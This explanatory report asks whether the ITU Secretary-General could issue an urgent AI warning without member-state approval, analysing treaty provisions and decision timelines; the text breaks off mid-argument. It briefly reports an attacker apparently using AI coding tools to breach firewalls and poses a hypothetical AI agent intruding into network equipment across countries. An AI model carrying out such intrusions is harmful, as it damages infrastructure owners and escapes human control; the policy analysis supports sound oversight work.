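# Could the International Telecommunication Union Send an Urgent AI Alert Without Member-State Approval?

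## What is the ITU, and what would an urgent AI alert ask of it?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments use it to share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, to agree technical standards that let networks in different countries work together, and to help poorer countries build networks. It has 194 member states and, according to ITU (2026), more than 1,000 members from industry and academia. The ITU does not run or police networks. It relies on governments, which must impose its treaties on the phone companies and satellite operators they authorise for international services.

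### Who governs the ITU and who runs it

Two treaties, the Constitution and the Convention, set up the ITU and its procedures. The Constitution contains the basic rules and prevails where the two conflict, while the Convention adds detail. Both are cited by paragraph number. For example, Constitution No. 47 is the rule on how often all the member states meet. The Constitution only outlines the elected officials' duties, so the rules on what a single official may do alone are mostly in the Convention.

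The ITU's supreme body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all member states every four years. It sets general policy and financial limits, amends the two treaties, and elects the people and states that run the ITU between conferences. The latest conference took place in Doha in November 2026. It lasted three weeks, and 179 member states took part, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026).

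Between these conferences, a Council of 48 elected member states governs the ITU. Under Constitution No. 68, the Council acts on behalf of the Plenipotentiary Conference, but only within the powers the conference has delegated to it. The Council's main 2026 session ran from 28 April to 8 May. The Doha conference has since elected the Council for 2027 to 2030, including Qatar, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar elected to ITU Council for 2027-2030 term* (2026).

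The ITU does its technical work in three Sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector deals with frequencies and orbits, the Telecommunication Standardization Sector with standards, and the Telecommunication Development Sector with help for developing countries. Each has its own periodic conference or assembly, an advisory group, a permanent office called a Bureau, and study groups in which experts from governments and industry draft standards and reports. The Radiocommunication Sector also has the Radio Regulations Board, a part-time panel of elected specialists who take up frequency matters that the ordinary rules of procedure cannot settle. Much of the ITU's expertise is in the study groups, but most of those experts work for a ministry or a company, not for the ITU.

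Five elected officials, who must all come from different countries, run the ITU from day to day: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the directors of the three Bureaux. The Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, won a second four-year term on 12 November 2026 with 164 of the 173 votes cast (Pham, 2026, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). She heads the General Secretariat and is the ITU's legal representative, and her deputy acts for her in her absence. The five meet as the Coordination Committee, an internal management team that advises her on matters including external relations and public information, both of which would cover an alert.

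Under No. 150 of the ITU Constitution, elected officials and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government. Under No. 151, member states must not try to influence them in their work. These provisions protect officials from government orders, but do not by themselves give them the power to issue a warning.

### Who has proposed that the UN watch for AI dangers

The idea of a UN role in AI emergencies dates from at least December 2023, when the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, published an interim report called *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report called for international institutions to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response, among other things. The body's more modest final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel, which could publish ad hoc reports on new risks,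 and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It deferred a stronger institution with monitoring and enforcement powers until the risks became more serious.

The UN system's 2024 white paper on AI governance, produced by a working group that the ITU and UNESCO led together, surveyed institutional models that UN bodies already use. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel. Its main product is an annual report, which would come too late in an emergency that lasts a weekend. None of these steps made the ITU responsible for urgent warnings.

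Governments also disagree about how far AI falls within the ITU's remit. The purposes in Article 1 of its Constitution concern telecommunications and do not mention AI, although member states agreed on work on AI standards and skills at their conference in Doha. The ITU's role in Internet governance, a related question, remained unresolved after that conference, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

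### A clock: the PHP flaws of October 2026

A software scare in the autumn of 2026 gives a rough measure of how quickly a warning would have to go out. It involved PHP, a programming language used by about three-quarters of the web. Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, recounts that researchers had suspected a weakness in PHP since 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until AI models from OpenAI helped them find a method. The pair of critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable web server without a password.

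Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws on Saturday 17 October, four days before there was a fix, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the public learned of the flaws on Tuesday 20 October, when PHP's developers announced that emergency patches were on the way. By then the details had reportedly leaked.

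Cybersecurity agencies needed about a day to warn organisations about two flaws in PHP. On Wednesday 21 October, while PHP was still preparing the patches, EU cybersecurity officials advised organisations that could not apply them to take affected systems offline (Geo News, 2026, *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*). PHP released the patches later that day (Rijo, 2026, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also told organisations that day to patch immediately, although it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*).

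It took longer to find out whether any attack had worked. On Thursday the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On Friday dozens of experts said much the same (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Most of the attack code in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions.

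The first solid evidence that the attack worked came by Monday 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had set up decoy servers and recorded 35 successful attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Karimi had deliberately made the decoys easy to break into, so the result proved that the attack was possible but gave little indication of how often it would work elsewhere.

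A security company called Dream later gave an earlier date for the first real break-ins. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), Dream found that a suspected Chinese attacker had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on Friday 23 and Saturday 24 October. The attacker began with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, narrowed them to 240 targets in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and appears to have used AI tools, including Claude Code and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is one company's reconstruction, and CISA declined to comment on it.

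The first attacks came five days after the fixes were released, judging by the decoy servers, or two or three days after if Dream's dates are right. A later warning would still have had some value. Greig's report of 23 October cites a count of more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services on affected versions, compared with about 1 million on a repaired version. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP had to patch again on 19 November, partly because one of the October fixes was incomplete. But to prevent the first break-ins, a warning had to go out within a couple of days.

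### The steps of an alert

Issuing an alert means receiving a report, checking it, judging it, wording a warning and sending it. People who ask whether the ITU "could send an alert" tend to treat these five steps as one, but the steps don't all have the same requirements.

The ITU needs no authority to receive a report, but someone has to read the message when it comes in, which is harder to ensure on a weekend.

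Checking needs skill and contacts more than permission. No. 18 of the ITU's Constitution already gives it the task of collecting information on telecommunication matters, so staff would hardly be overstepping if they phoned a ministry or manufacturer to ask what it was seeing. But the first answer may be wrong. Two large security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, each reported a successful PHP2Shell attack that week and then withdrew the claim, even though both had engineers and live data. The ITU would depend on what others chose to tell it.

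Judging is the step at which somebody decides whether the danger is real and grave enough to warn about. Authority does matter here, because the decision commits the organisation. By Thursday 22 October, officials in several countries agreed that there had been many attempts and no known success, but that agreement did not settle how strongly to warn. A warning that is too strong or too weak can do harm. Banks in Japan had gone offline by then, and within a week the security community was facing criticism because the threat had been slow to appear, as Jones (2026) noted in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*.

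Choosing the wording of an alert often involves a substantive decision. When CISA added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, many readers could have thought that attackers had broken in somewhere. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, explains that the agency's rules also count failed attempts as "active exploitation". The sender of an alert needs little authority to describe what someone has reported, but much more to name a country or company as the source of the danger or to tell governments to disconnect equipment.

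Sending an alert also requires authority, at least through official channels. The ITU usually uses a circular letter, which the Secretary-General or a Bureau director sends to all administrations (the ministries or regulators that act for each member state). Readers treat such a letter as a statement by the ITU, whatever disclaimers it contains.

How much authority the ITU needs depends on whether it issues an alert or relays one. Issuing an alert means judging that a danger exists and warning of it in the ITU's own name, so the ITU has to carry out all five steps. Relaying an alert means passing on a warning that another body has written and is responsible for. That body has already judged the danger and chosen the words, but ITU staff still have to confirm that the message really comes from the body named on it, and somebody still has to approve sending it.

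In practice, relaying someone else's warning can still require the ITU to make judgements. Suppose that on 22 October it had relayed the EU advice to take unpatched systems offline but left out the German view that the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. Even without writing a word of its own, the ITU would have made a choice about how frightened its readers should be. Summarising a long technical notice or hurriedly translating one into the ITU's six official languages raises the same problem. The safest option is to relay the complete text with its author's name at the top, but that is also the least suited to a reader in a small ministry who needs to know what to do.

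### The Friday-evening scenario

On a Friday evening in Geneva, a government tells the ITU that an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a long task without a person directing each step, is breaking into network equipment in several countries. The government has records of the intrusions on its own networks but only second-hand reports of those elsewhere. It does not know who started the agent or whether anyone can stop it, and it wants every member state warned that night.

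The case deliberately involves network equipment, which is telecommunications on almost any reading of the Constitution, so the dispute about AI matters less than it would if the agent were, say, emptying bank accounts. The case is still hard for the ITU in other respects. The evidence is partial, the offices are closing, and the message goes to ministries and regulators that must find someone on duty and then reach the operators who own the equipment.

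The request depends largely on whether the government will be named as the warning's author. If it supplies a finished warning and agrees to be named, it is asking the ITU to relay the warning. If it wants to stay anonymous, perhaps to avoid revealing that its own networks are vulnerable, no other body answers for the content. The ITU would then have to issue the alert itself, on evidence it cannot fully check before morning.

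The PHP case suggests that waiting for office hours, the natural response, might delay an alert until much of the damage is done. If Dream's dates are right, a notice sent from Geneva on Monday 26 October would have come after most of the 24 firewalls had been breached.

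## How long do member states take to decide something at the ITU?

If the ITU consulted its member states before sending a warning on that Friday evening, the warning would almost certainly go out too late. The fastest route to a formal decision would take about a week if everything went well, and in recent cases it took more than three weeks. Other routes take months or years. Most of this time goes to notice periods, reply deadlines and translation, which delay a decision even when all the states agree.

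### The Plenipotentiary Conference

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the slowest route. Its next regular meeting, four years after Doha, is due in 2030 (Constitution No. 47).

Nos. 59A to 59D of the ITU Constitution allow for an extraordinary conference between regular ones, with an agenda restricted to specific matters. A regular conference can order one in advance, but that doesn't help once an emergency has begun. Otherwise, two-thirds of the member states (130 of 194) must support it, either by writing individually to the Secretary-General or by approving a proposal from the Council.

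An extraordinary conference needs 130 member states to agree, which is hard to achieve because many governments do not answer the ITU's letters. The ITU consulted all its members in 2020 and again in the winter of 2020–21. Only 103 states replied the first time and 108 the second, although they had about a month or more to do so and almost all that replied supported the proposals.

The notice period adds to that time. Under ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, the host government sends invitations a year before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens (No. 5), and the same timetable applies if the ITU itself holds the conference in Geneva (No. 35). Governments should submit their proposals four months ahead (No. 40), although the Secretary-General still circulates late ones. The General Rules contain no shorter timetable for an extraordinary conference. If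 130 governments were alarmed enough to request one, they would probably find a way to shorten the year's notice, but they would still need months to agree on a place and date, draft proposals and send delegations.

The ITU's elected officials and staff could not speed this up themselves, because they may not submit proposals to a conference (General Rules, No. 44). A government would have to submit one, and a second delegation would have to support it before anyone could discuss it (No. 90).

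Calling an extra meeting of the standardization assembly would be no quicker. A quarter of the member states (49) can request one. The Secretary-General then gives all member states six weeks to say whether they accept the proposed place and dates, and another six weeks if a majority does not. Invitations again go out a year before the meeting.

### The Council

The Council is much smaller and meets every year in Geneva (Convention No. 51). According to ITU's *Welcome toolkit for newly appointed councillors* (2023), its ordinary session lasts nine days. Members propose agenda items at least eight weeks before the session and submit written contributions 14 days before it, so that the secretariat can translate them into six languages.

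Unless the emergency falls within those nine days, someone has to convene the Council. Under No. 53 of the ITU Convention, the chair may do so when a majority of the Council's members (25 of 48) ask. The chair may also act without such a request, but only in the circumstances described in No. 18, which concerns vacancies in the posts of Secretary-General and Deputy Secretary-General and does not cover an AI emergency.

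No. 53 contains no minimum notice period, so in principle 25 governments could write to the chair on Saturday and the Council could meet on Monday. But for a valid vote, two-thirds of the members with voting rights must be represented in person, which is 32 members if none has lost its vote by falling behind on its contributions. Under No. 56, states should send telecommunications officials where possible, and most of those officials would need a flight to Geneva and instructions from their ministers. For the most recent extraordinary session, *Convening of an Extraordinary session of the Council* (Tijani, 2026) gave members 25 days' notice of a three-hour meeting in August 2026 and cited no request from a majority of them. If governments were seriously alarmed, a week seems possible, but that is an estimate without precedent.

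No. 54 of the Convention appears to prevent the Council from making a decision at short notice by emailing its 48 members and counting the replies. The Council "shall take decisions only in session", except that, while in session, it may agree to decide a specific issue by correspondence. Read literally, this requires the Council to meet before it can decide anything by email.

Rule 3.1 of the Council's Rules of Procedure lets councillors consult each other by correspondence between sessions, either informally or through the chair with the Secretary-General's help. Over a weekend, the chair could probably find out what the most interested governments thought. Their answers would not amount to a decision, but they might matter a good deal to an official considering whether to act without one.

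### Consensus, and when the Council votes

The toolkit defines consensus at the ITU as the absence of any serious objection, so it does not require everyone to agree. It describes a Council vote as exceptional. The Council's working groups and its committee on administration never vote. If they cannot reach consensus, the matter goes to the full Council.

The full Council can vote, and a proposal passes if a majority of those voting for or against support it. With 32 members present and none abstaining, 17 could carry a decision for an organisation of 194 member states. A tie defeats the proposal. If abstentions make up more than half of all the votes cast, the Council must reconsider the matter at a later meeting, where it ignores abstentions. Conferences follow similar rules, with a quorum of just over half the accredited delegations. Any two delegations at a conference can insist on a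 roll call, and any five on a secret ballot.

A vote takes minutes once the chair calls it, but consensus takes longer because delegations try hard to avoid a vote. They ask for different wording or another day. The chair usually has reason to agree, because the ITU depends on governments to act on its decisions, and a warning that passed by 17 votes to 15 would go to many ministries that had just voted against it.

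Consensus would be hard to reach in the Friday-evening case. The reports from abroad are second-hand and nobody knows who started the agent, so any state that feared being blamed could object that the facts were not yet established. Because that would be true, other delegations would find the objection hard to dismiss.

Even a scheduling question can take days. In November 2020, councillors needed to choose new dates for the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, the meeting held every four years to direct the ITU's standards work. ITU's *Compilation of the outcomes of discussions of the virtual consultations of councillors* (2021) lists written contributions from India, Canada and the United States, a joint one from Russia and three other former Soviet republics, and another from 18 European countries. The councillors began their discussion on a Monday and settled the matter that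 Wednesday. When the ITU then asked all its member states about the new dates, 106 said yes and one said no.

### What the Council did in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic provides the best evidence of how fast the Council can decide when it cannot meet. Members had plenty of reason to act quickly and agreed on most items.

The Council was due to meet in Geneva from 9 to 19 June 2020. When that became impossible, the then Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, suggested an online session and asked the 48 members for their views. Of the 36 that replied, one preferred to wait until people could travel. Many were in favour, but several set conditions: the meeting should not count as a Council session, should take no decisions, should last no more than five days of three hours each, and should cover only urgent, undisputed matters.

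As chair, Azzouz (2020) accepted most of this in *Organization of a virtual consultation of councillors*. The members would hold a "virtual consultation", which could only draw up proposed conclusions for the Council to confirm later. If there was no consensus and even one Council member objected to a conclusion, the item would go to the next in-person session, so any member could delay a decision even if it could not block it.

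Decisions could be delayed for months. In June 2020, councillors put off items including the theme of World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, an annual celebration, even though the secretariat had listed it as urgent. They returned to it in November and approved "Accelerating digital transformation in challenging times" by correspondence in December, about 28 weeks after they had first discussed it. ITU records from June 2020 also show that a revised decision on fees for satellite filings needed a new start date because the Council had not met. The Council was still holding virtual consultations in June 2021.

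For items that could not wait, Azzouz used a vote by correspondence under Rule 3.2 of the Council's Rules of Procedure. This is hard to reconcile with Convention No. 54, under which the Council agrees in session to decide an issue that way, because the virtual consultation was expressly not a session. No. 54 also refers to "any specific issue", which seems to mean an issue that the members have before them, though one could argue that the Council, which adopts its own Rules of Procedure (No. 61B), had already agreed in general terms by adopting Rule 3.2. The Council took many decisions this way in 2020, which is a useful precedent for anyone who needs a quick vote in an emergency, but an unhappy government could challenge it.

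Two of the questions, on the dates of the standardization assembly and the agenda of the 2023 radio conference, also needed the agreement of the ITU's whole membership, so the ITU held two consultations, one after the other.

| Step | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual consultation of councillors | 9–12 June 2020 | 16–20 November 2020 |
| Ballot goes to Council members | 26 June | 27 November |
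| Council result; letter goes to all member states | 3 August | 22 December |
| Result from all member states | 2 September | 3 February 2021 |
| Time from first ballot to final result | 68 days | 68 days |

The first Council ballot took 38 days from posting to result. For the second, *Consultation by correspondence on outcomes of discussions of the second Virtual consultation* (Azzouz, 2020) gave members 24 days, until 21 December, and the result came out a day after the deadline. By then the secretariat had introduced an online voting form, which was in English only.

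The first consultation of all member states took 30 days (Zhao, 2020, *Results of consultations on Change of dates of WTSA-20*). The second took 43 days, over Christmas and New Year (Zhao, 2021, *Results of consultations on Change of dates of WTSA-20*). Hardly any states disagreed in either consultation. In the first, 101 states accepted the new dates and two abstained, and all 103 that replied accepted the radio conference's agenda.

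The Council could probably have voted faster. On 14 May 2020 Azzouz gave Council members eight days to say which items they wanted to discuss, so a deadline of about a week has a precedent, although choosing agenda items commits a government to much less than approving a warning does. Translation also limits how fast the Council can vote. The page for ITU's *Consultations on outcomes of discussions of the Virtual consultation of councillors* (2020) shows that the secretariat posted the English ballot on 26 June, the French and Spanish versions on 30 June, and the Arabic and Chinese on 1 July. If Dream's dates are right, those five days are longer than the period in which a warning about the PHP flaws could have prevented the first break-ins. A one-page alert would be much quicker to translate than a ballot with long annexes, but the translators would have to work on a Saturday.

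Some members also wanted a slower process. Russia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan raised concerns about the agenda of the November consultation, and the councillors then agreed on a rule for late papers. If the secretariat had published a document less than 30 days before the meeting, formal consultation on it could start only at a Council meeting or virtual consultation at least a month after publication. Such a rule gives small ministries time to read and keeps the secretariat from gaining power over members by surprising them with late papers. But it would also keep an urgent paper from going to a vote for at least a month.

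### Convention No. 79: the Council's power to fill urgent gaps

No. 79 of the Convention seems to have been written with emergencies in mind. It lets the Council take any necessary steps "provisionally to resolve questions" that the Constitution, the Convention and the ITU's binding regulations do not cover and that cannot wait for the next competent conference. The Council needs the agreement of a majority of the member states. There is no well-known case of the Council using this power.

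Governments might dispute whether an AI emergency meets the first test. The ITU's treaties contain no procedure for AI alerts, which looks like a gap. A sceptical government could reply that the omission is deliberate because members never wanted such a procedure. Governments that consider AI outside the ITU's purposes could also deny that there is any question for the ITU to resolve. That argument would be weaker on Friday evening, when the agent is attacking network equipment.

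No. 78 is easier to use than No. 79 because the Council does not have to consult the wider membership. It lets the Council take any other action it thinks necessary for the proper functioning of the ITU, as far as the treaties permit. If the treaties already allow an alert, the Council could tell the Secretary-General to send one under No. 78; otherwise it would need No. 79.

When the ITU consults its whole membership, many states do not reply, so whether a proposal has a majority depends heavily on whether those states are counted. Under Convention No. 47, in the consultations listed there, the ITU disregards states that miss the deadline and requires a majority of those that replied. If half the states or fewer reply, the ITU consults them again, and the second result stands regardless of how many take part.

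The ITU's Legal Counsel described this procedure to the Council in 2025, when members were settling the venue of the 2027 radio conference. According to ITU records, a simple majority would confirm the Council's choice if at least 50 per cent of states took part. Otherwise, the ITU would run a second consultation without counting the absentees. The rule made it easier to change the assembly's dates in 2020. At least 87 of the 173 states that then had the right to vote had to reply, but once they had, 51 votes were enough because abstentions were not counted either.

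But No. 79 is not on the list in No. 47. The list names five provisions of the Convention and five of the General Rules, including those on the dates and places of conferences, on calling or cancelling them, and on the radio conference's agenda. The omission does not look accidental. No. 79 is also missing from the differently numbered list in ITU's text of the Convention as it stood after the 1998 conference. According to the marginal notes in the current Convention, member states revised both No. 47 and No. 79 in 1998 and again in 2002, but they did not add No. 79 to the list either time.

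The drafters of the treaties also specified the effect they wanted silence to have, in different terms, for cases where a state outside the UN applies to join the ITU between conferences. The Secretary-General consults the members, and any member that has not replied within four months counts as having abstained (Constitution No. 23).

One argument for applying No. 47 anyway is that it would be strange if member states could move a conference with 51 votes but needed nearly twice as many to deal with an emergency. The ITU also has a settled routine for consulting its members, and staff under pressure would naturally use it. These are good reasons to amend No. 47, but not very good reasons to read it as though it had already been amended. A provisional power to fill gaps in a treaty is a large one, and it makes sense that states would want a majority of all members behind it.

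The stricter reading is the better one, and under it 98 of the 194 member states have to agree. The number might be lower if the ITU counted only states with the right to vote, as it did in 2020, when 87 of 173 would have been a majority. Either way, states that did not answer would in effect count against the proposal.

The proposals of 2020 and 2021 received 101, 103 and 106 votes in favour, three to eight more than a threshold of 98 would have required. Those proposals concerned the dates of a meeting and an agenda, but on a warning about AI, a dozen cautious governments could block the proposal by not replying.

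No. 79 is also slow to use because both the Council and the wider membership have to act, which took 68 days in each round of 2020–21. No. 79 doesn't require one to act before the other, so the ITU could consult both at once. It would still need answers from about a hundred governments, and in its faster attempt it got 103 in 30 days. No. 79 therefore could not produce the first warning in an emergency, but it might be useful in one that lasts for months, for example to give the Secretary-General temporary authority to issue further warnings.

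### Study groups and the approval of standards

In 2020, the ITU's standardization study groups could take decisions online, but the Council's members refused to let their own online meeting decide anything. According to ITU records of the November consultation, the study groups had been meeting online since March without any particular difficulty. Participants agreed at the start of each meeting that they could take decisions by consensus, and the ITU's Legal Adviser endorsed this arrangement.

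Even so, a study group needs weeks at best to approve a standard, counting from a meeting that may itself be months away. The faster of the two approval procedures, set out in Recommendation A.8, is for technical texts. A study group agrees at a meeting that a draft is ready, and the ITU then posts it for a last round of comments from governments and companies. The standard is approved unless somebody raises a substantial problem, in which case the experts have to revise the draft and either post it again or take it to another meeting.

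Texts that affect regulation or policy go through the slower procedure, which is set out in Resolution 1 of the standardization assembly and takes months. A study group first decides that the draft is mature enough. The Bureau director then consults governments in writing, and the group makes its decision at a later meeting, where one government's opposition can block approval. A text on how governments should respond to a dangerous AI system would probably have to follow this procedure.

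A standard would make a poor alert even if a study group could approve one overnight. Standards describe how equipment or procedures should work in general, for readers who will design or buy something over the next few years. An alert warns of a specific, current danger, and someone has to correct or withdraw it as the facts change, as Sophos and Palo Alto Networks did with their PHP reports. A study group would have to repeat the approval procedure to correct a mistaken standard.

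A study group can usefully set the format of an alert before anyone needs it, with its experts working at their usual pace. A standard could require each alert to state who wrote it, which equipment is affected, how sure the author is, what operators should do and when the warning expires. It could also specify how recipients check that the message is genuine. With fixed categories, much of the text could be translated into all six languages beforehand, so staff would need to translate only a few free-text sentences in an emergency. The standard would shorten the time needed to word and check an alert, but it would not give anyone the authority to send one.

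### The Friday-evening scenario by each route

The times in the table below run from when the government contacts Geneva to when member states decide. They exclude the time needed to send the warning afterwards. The shortest times are estimates that assume willing governments and a secretariat that works through the weekend.

| Route | What has to happen | Shortest realistic time, in days | What it took recently, in days |
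|---|---|---|---|
| Informal sounding of Council members | The chair contacts members; the result binds nobody | 1 to 3 | No comparable case |
| Extraordinary Council session | 25 members ask for it and 32 attend | About 7 | 25 (August 2026) |
| Council vote by correspondence | The chair sends a ballot and 25 members agree | About 8 | 38 and 25 (2020) |
| Convention No. 79 | The Council acts and 98 member states agree | About 30, if the ITU consults both at once | 68, twice, for similar two-stage consultations (2020–21) |
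| Study-group standard | A study group meets, members comment and nobody objects | Several weeks from the group's next meeting; months by the slower procedure | Not an alert in any case |
| Ordinary Council session | Wait for the yearly session | 0 if the Council is sitting, otherwise up to about 350 | Yearly |
| Extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference | 130 member states agree, then a year's notice | About 400, or some months if states waive the notice | No comparable case |
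| Ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference | Wait until 2030 | About 1,400 | Every four years |

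## What may the Secretary-General decide alone?

Member states could not decide before that weekend ended, so the government's request would fall to Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General. The ITU's treaties contain no rule on whether she may issue emergency warnings. She can probably send a short, factual warning about attacks on network equipment, because publishing information on telecommunications is already part of her job. No. 109 of the Convention, an emergency clause, would help her if the other elected officials objected. The clause probably would not let her send anything that the ITU has no power to send.

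### Her ordinary powers

The ITU Constitution gives the Secretary-General a few functions and leaves the rest to the Convention (No. 73A). Most of the functions listed in Nos. 83 to 105 of the Convention concern budgets, staff and conferences. The provisions in this table could matter for an alert.

| Provision | What the Secretary-General may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution No. 73 bis | Act as the ITU's legal representative | Leaves open what she may sign |
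| Constitution No. 74 | Coordinate the ITU's activities, with the Coordination Committee's help | The Bureau directors are elected too, and run their own offices |
| Constitution No. 75 | Manage administration and money | She is responsible to the Council for both |
| Convention No. 93 | Move staff temporarily to other work | She must consult the Bureau directors concerned |
| Convention No. 98 | Publish and distribute bulletins and other documents | The Council keeps a list of documents to be published |
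| Convention No. 99 | Publish a journal of telecommunication information | It appears periodically |
| Convention No. 103 | Perform the ITU's other secretarial functions | "Secretarial" suggests routine work |
| Convention No. 104 | Perform any function the Council entrusts to her | The Council must act first |
| Convention No. 109 | Decide without a majority of the Coordination Committee | Only in exceptional and urgent cases, with a written report |

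Bogdan-Martin signs for the ITU as its legal representative, so governments could treat a letter from her as the ITU's own. However, that role does not determine which letters she may send. Until 2006, the provision naming the Secretary-General as legal representative was in a list of the office's duties, as No. 76. The proposals that ITU published for that year's Plenipotentiary Conference include one from the United States to move the provision to a separate paragraph. The conference moved it without changing the wording, so the move is not evidence of a wider power.

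The United States also proposed in 2006 to make the Secretary-General responsible to the Council for the performance of all his duties. The current treaties make him responsible to it only for administration and finance. A councillor who disliked an alert would therefore have a firmer legal basis for questioning its cost than its wording, although the Council, as governing body, would no doubt discuss both.

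The Secretary-General would need engineers to check the report that night. Staff appointed to assist a Bureau director work under that director's direct orders (Convention No. 92), so she could not instruct them herself. But No. 93 lets her reassign staff temporarily after consulting the director, even if the director does not consent.

### Publishing information: Convention Nos. 98 and 99

No. 18 of the Constitution gives the ITU the task of publishing information on telecommunication matters but does not assign it to anyone in particular. Nos. 98 and 99 of the Convention assign much of that task to the Secretary-General.

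Under No. 98, the Secretary-General must take the action needed for the "timely publication and distribution" of several kinds of document, including information bulletins and papers prepared by her secretariat. A one-page notice about attacks on routers fits that description well, and No. 98 does not require governments to approve each item.

The Council's list may limit what the Secretary-General can publish alone. No. 98 ends by requiring the Council to keep a list of documents to be published, after consulting the relevant conference, "with respect to service documents" and any others that a conference has asked the ITU to publish. If the phrase beginning "with respect to" describes what goes on the list, the list covers only those documents, and the Secretary-General may publish information bulletins even if they aren't on it. If the phrase only describes when the Council has to consult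 a conference, the list covers everything, and a new kind of bulletin would need the Council's approval first. The narrower list is more plausible, because a Council that meets once a year could hardly keep track of every paper that has to go out promptly. But the Council could list broad categories, so the point is open to argument.

No. 99 concerns a journal, which is unsuitable for an urgent alert. The provision is useful mainly as evidence of how much discretion member states have given the Secretary-General over information. She may fill the journal with material she has collected herself, including from other international organisations, and no government has to approve an issue before it is published.

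When member states wanted the Coordination Committee involved in a decision, they wrote that into the Convention. The Secretary-General prepares the draft budget "after consultation with" the Committee (No. 100). Under No. 486, as ITU reproduced it in the 2006 proposals, he could accept voluntary contributions only "in agreement with" the Committee. Nos. 98 and 99 do not mention the Committee, so on that wording the Secretary-General did not need its agreement to publish a bulletin.

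A sceptical government could object that these rules only put the Secretary-General in charge of printing and distributing documents, whereas an alert also commits the ITU to a judgement that a danger is real. The objection has some merit, but No. 98 covers documents that the General Secretariat prepares, and nobody can prepare a bulletin or collect material for a journal without judging what is reliable and worth including. That answer is good enough for a notice that describes the attacks and lists the affected equipment, but much weaker for one that tells governments to disconnect the equipment, because giving advice goes beyond publishing information.

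### What Convention No. 109 allows

The Secretary-General chairs the Coordination Committee, which has five members. Under No. 109, they try to reach unanimous conclusions. If she lacks the support of a majority, she may "in exceptional circumstances take decisions, on the Chairman's own responsibility". She must judge that the matter is urgent and cannot wait for the next session of the Council. She must then report promptly in writing to the Council's 48 member states, giving her reasons and attaching any written views from other Committee members. If a matter is important but not urgent, it goes to the Council's next session.

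The power belongs to whoever chairs the Committee, so the Deputy Secretary-General could use it if Bogdan-Martin were on a long flight (Constitution No. 148). No third person is in line to chair. If both posts fall vacant, the longest-serving Bureau director takes over for up to 90 days (ITU Convention No. 16), but this rule doesn't apply when both officials are only unreachable for a weekend.

The Committee can meet at very short notice. No. 110 requires a meeting at least once a month, sets no notice period, and lets any two members ask for an extra one. ITU's *The Coordination Committee*, a page of summary records, lists a meeting in September 2025 with an additional session the next day. But it lists only six meetings in 2021 and six in 2022, despite the monthly rule, and none between 27 February and 22 April 2020, as the pandemic spread worldwide. The five officials may well have spoken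 informally in those eight weeks, but the Committee's record of formal meetings does not look much like that of an emergency body.

The institution dates back to at least 1965, when ITU's *International Telecommunication Convention* (1965) had an article on it. No. 109 has had its present form since 1998. The current edition marks it "PP-98", which, according to ITU's *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union* (2011), means that the provision was part of the 1992 treaties and that the 1998 conference amended it. The text in force in 2000 has the same number and wording.

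However, a neighbouring provision has changed. No. 111 of the 2000 ITU Convention made reports of the Committee's proceedings available to Council members on request, but they are now available to all member states. If a Secretary-General overrode the Committee today, governments outside the Council could find out from these reports.

There is no known record of No. 109 being used. The best evidence is ITU's *Comments of Secretary-General and Deputy Secretary General* (2005), which says the provision "has not been invoked in recent times". The Committee met about 21 times a year between 1999 and 2003, so its members had many opportunities to disagree. The comments do not cover the past two decades, but any use since then should have produced a written report to the Council's members, and no such report is known.

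The lack of precedent is weak evidence of what No. 109 permits, because the Committee has seldom needed the provision. According to the 2005 comments, the Committee worked by consensus and spent much of its time on staff and money matters, such as rules on mobile phones and a cut in travel costs. A Secretary-General would rarely have to overrule colleagues on such matters before the Council next met.

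In a resolution of the 2002 Plenipotentiary Conference, member states called it "imperative" that No. 109 be "strictly applied" (reproduced in ITU's *Council Working Group on Resolution 108*, 2004). The resolution gives no reason. The same text cites a UN inspection that had found "a certain inertia" at the top of the ITU, so some governments may have wanted the Secretary-General to use the power when it was needed. But "strictly" more naturally refers to the conditions, and a Secretary-General who relied on No. 109 would be wise to meet each one and keep a record of doing so.

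### The argument that No. 109 covers an AI alert

The argument has five steps:

1. The Coordination Committee deals with external relations and public information (Constitution No. 149).
2. A warning about an AI agent that is attacking networks is public information.
3. The chair may therefore decide to send one without a majority, if the other conditions of No. 109 are met.
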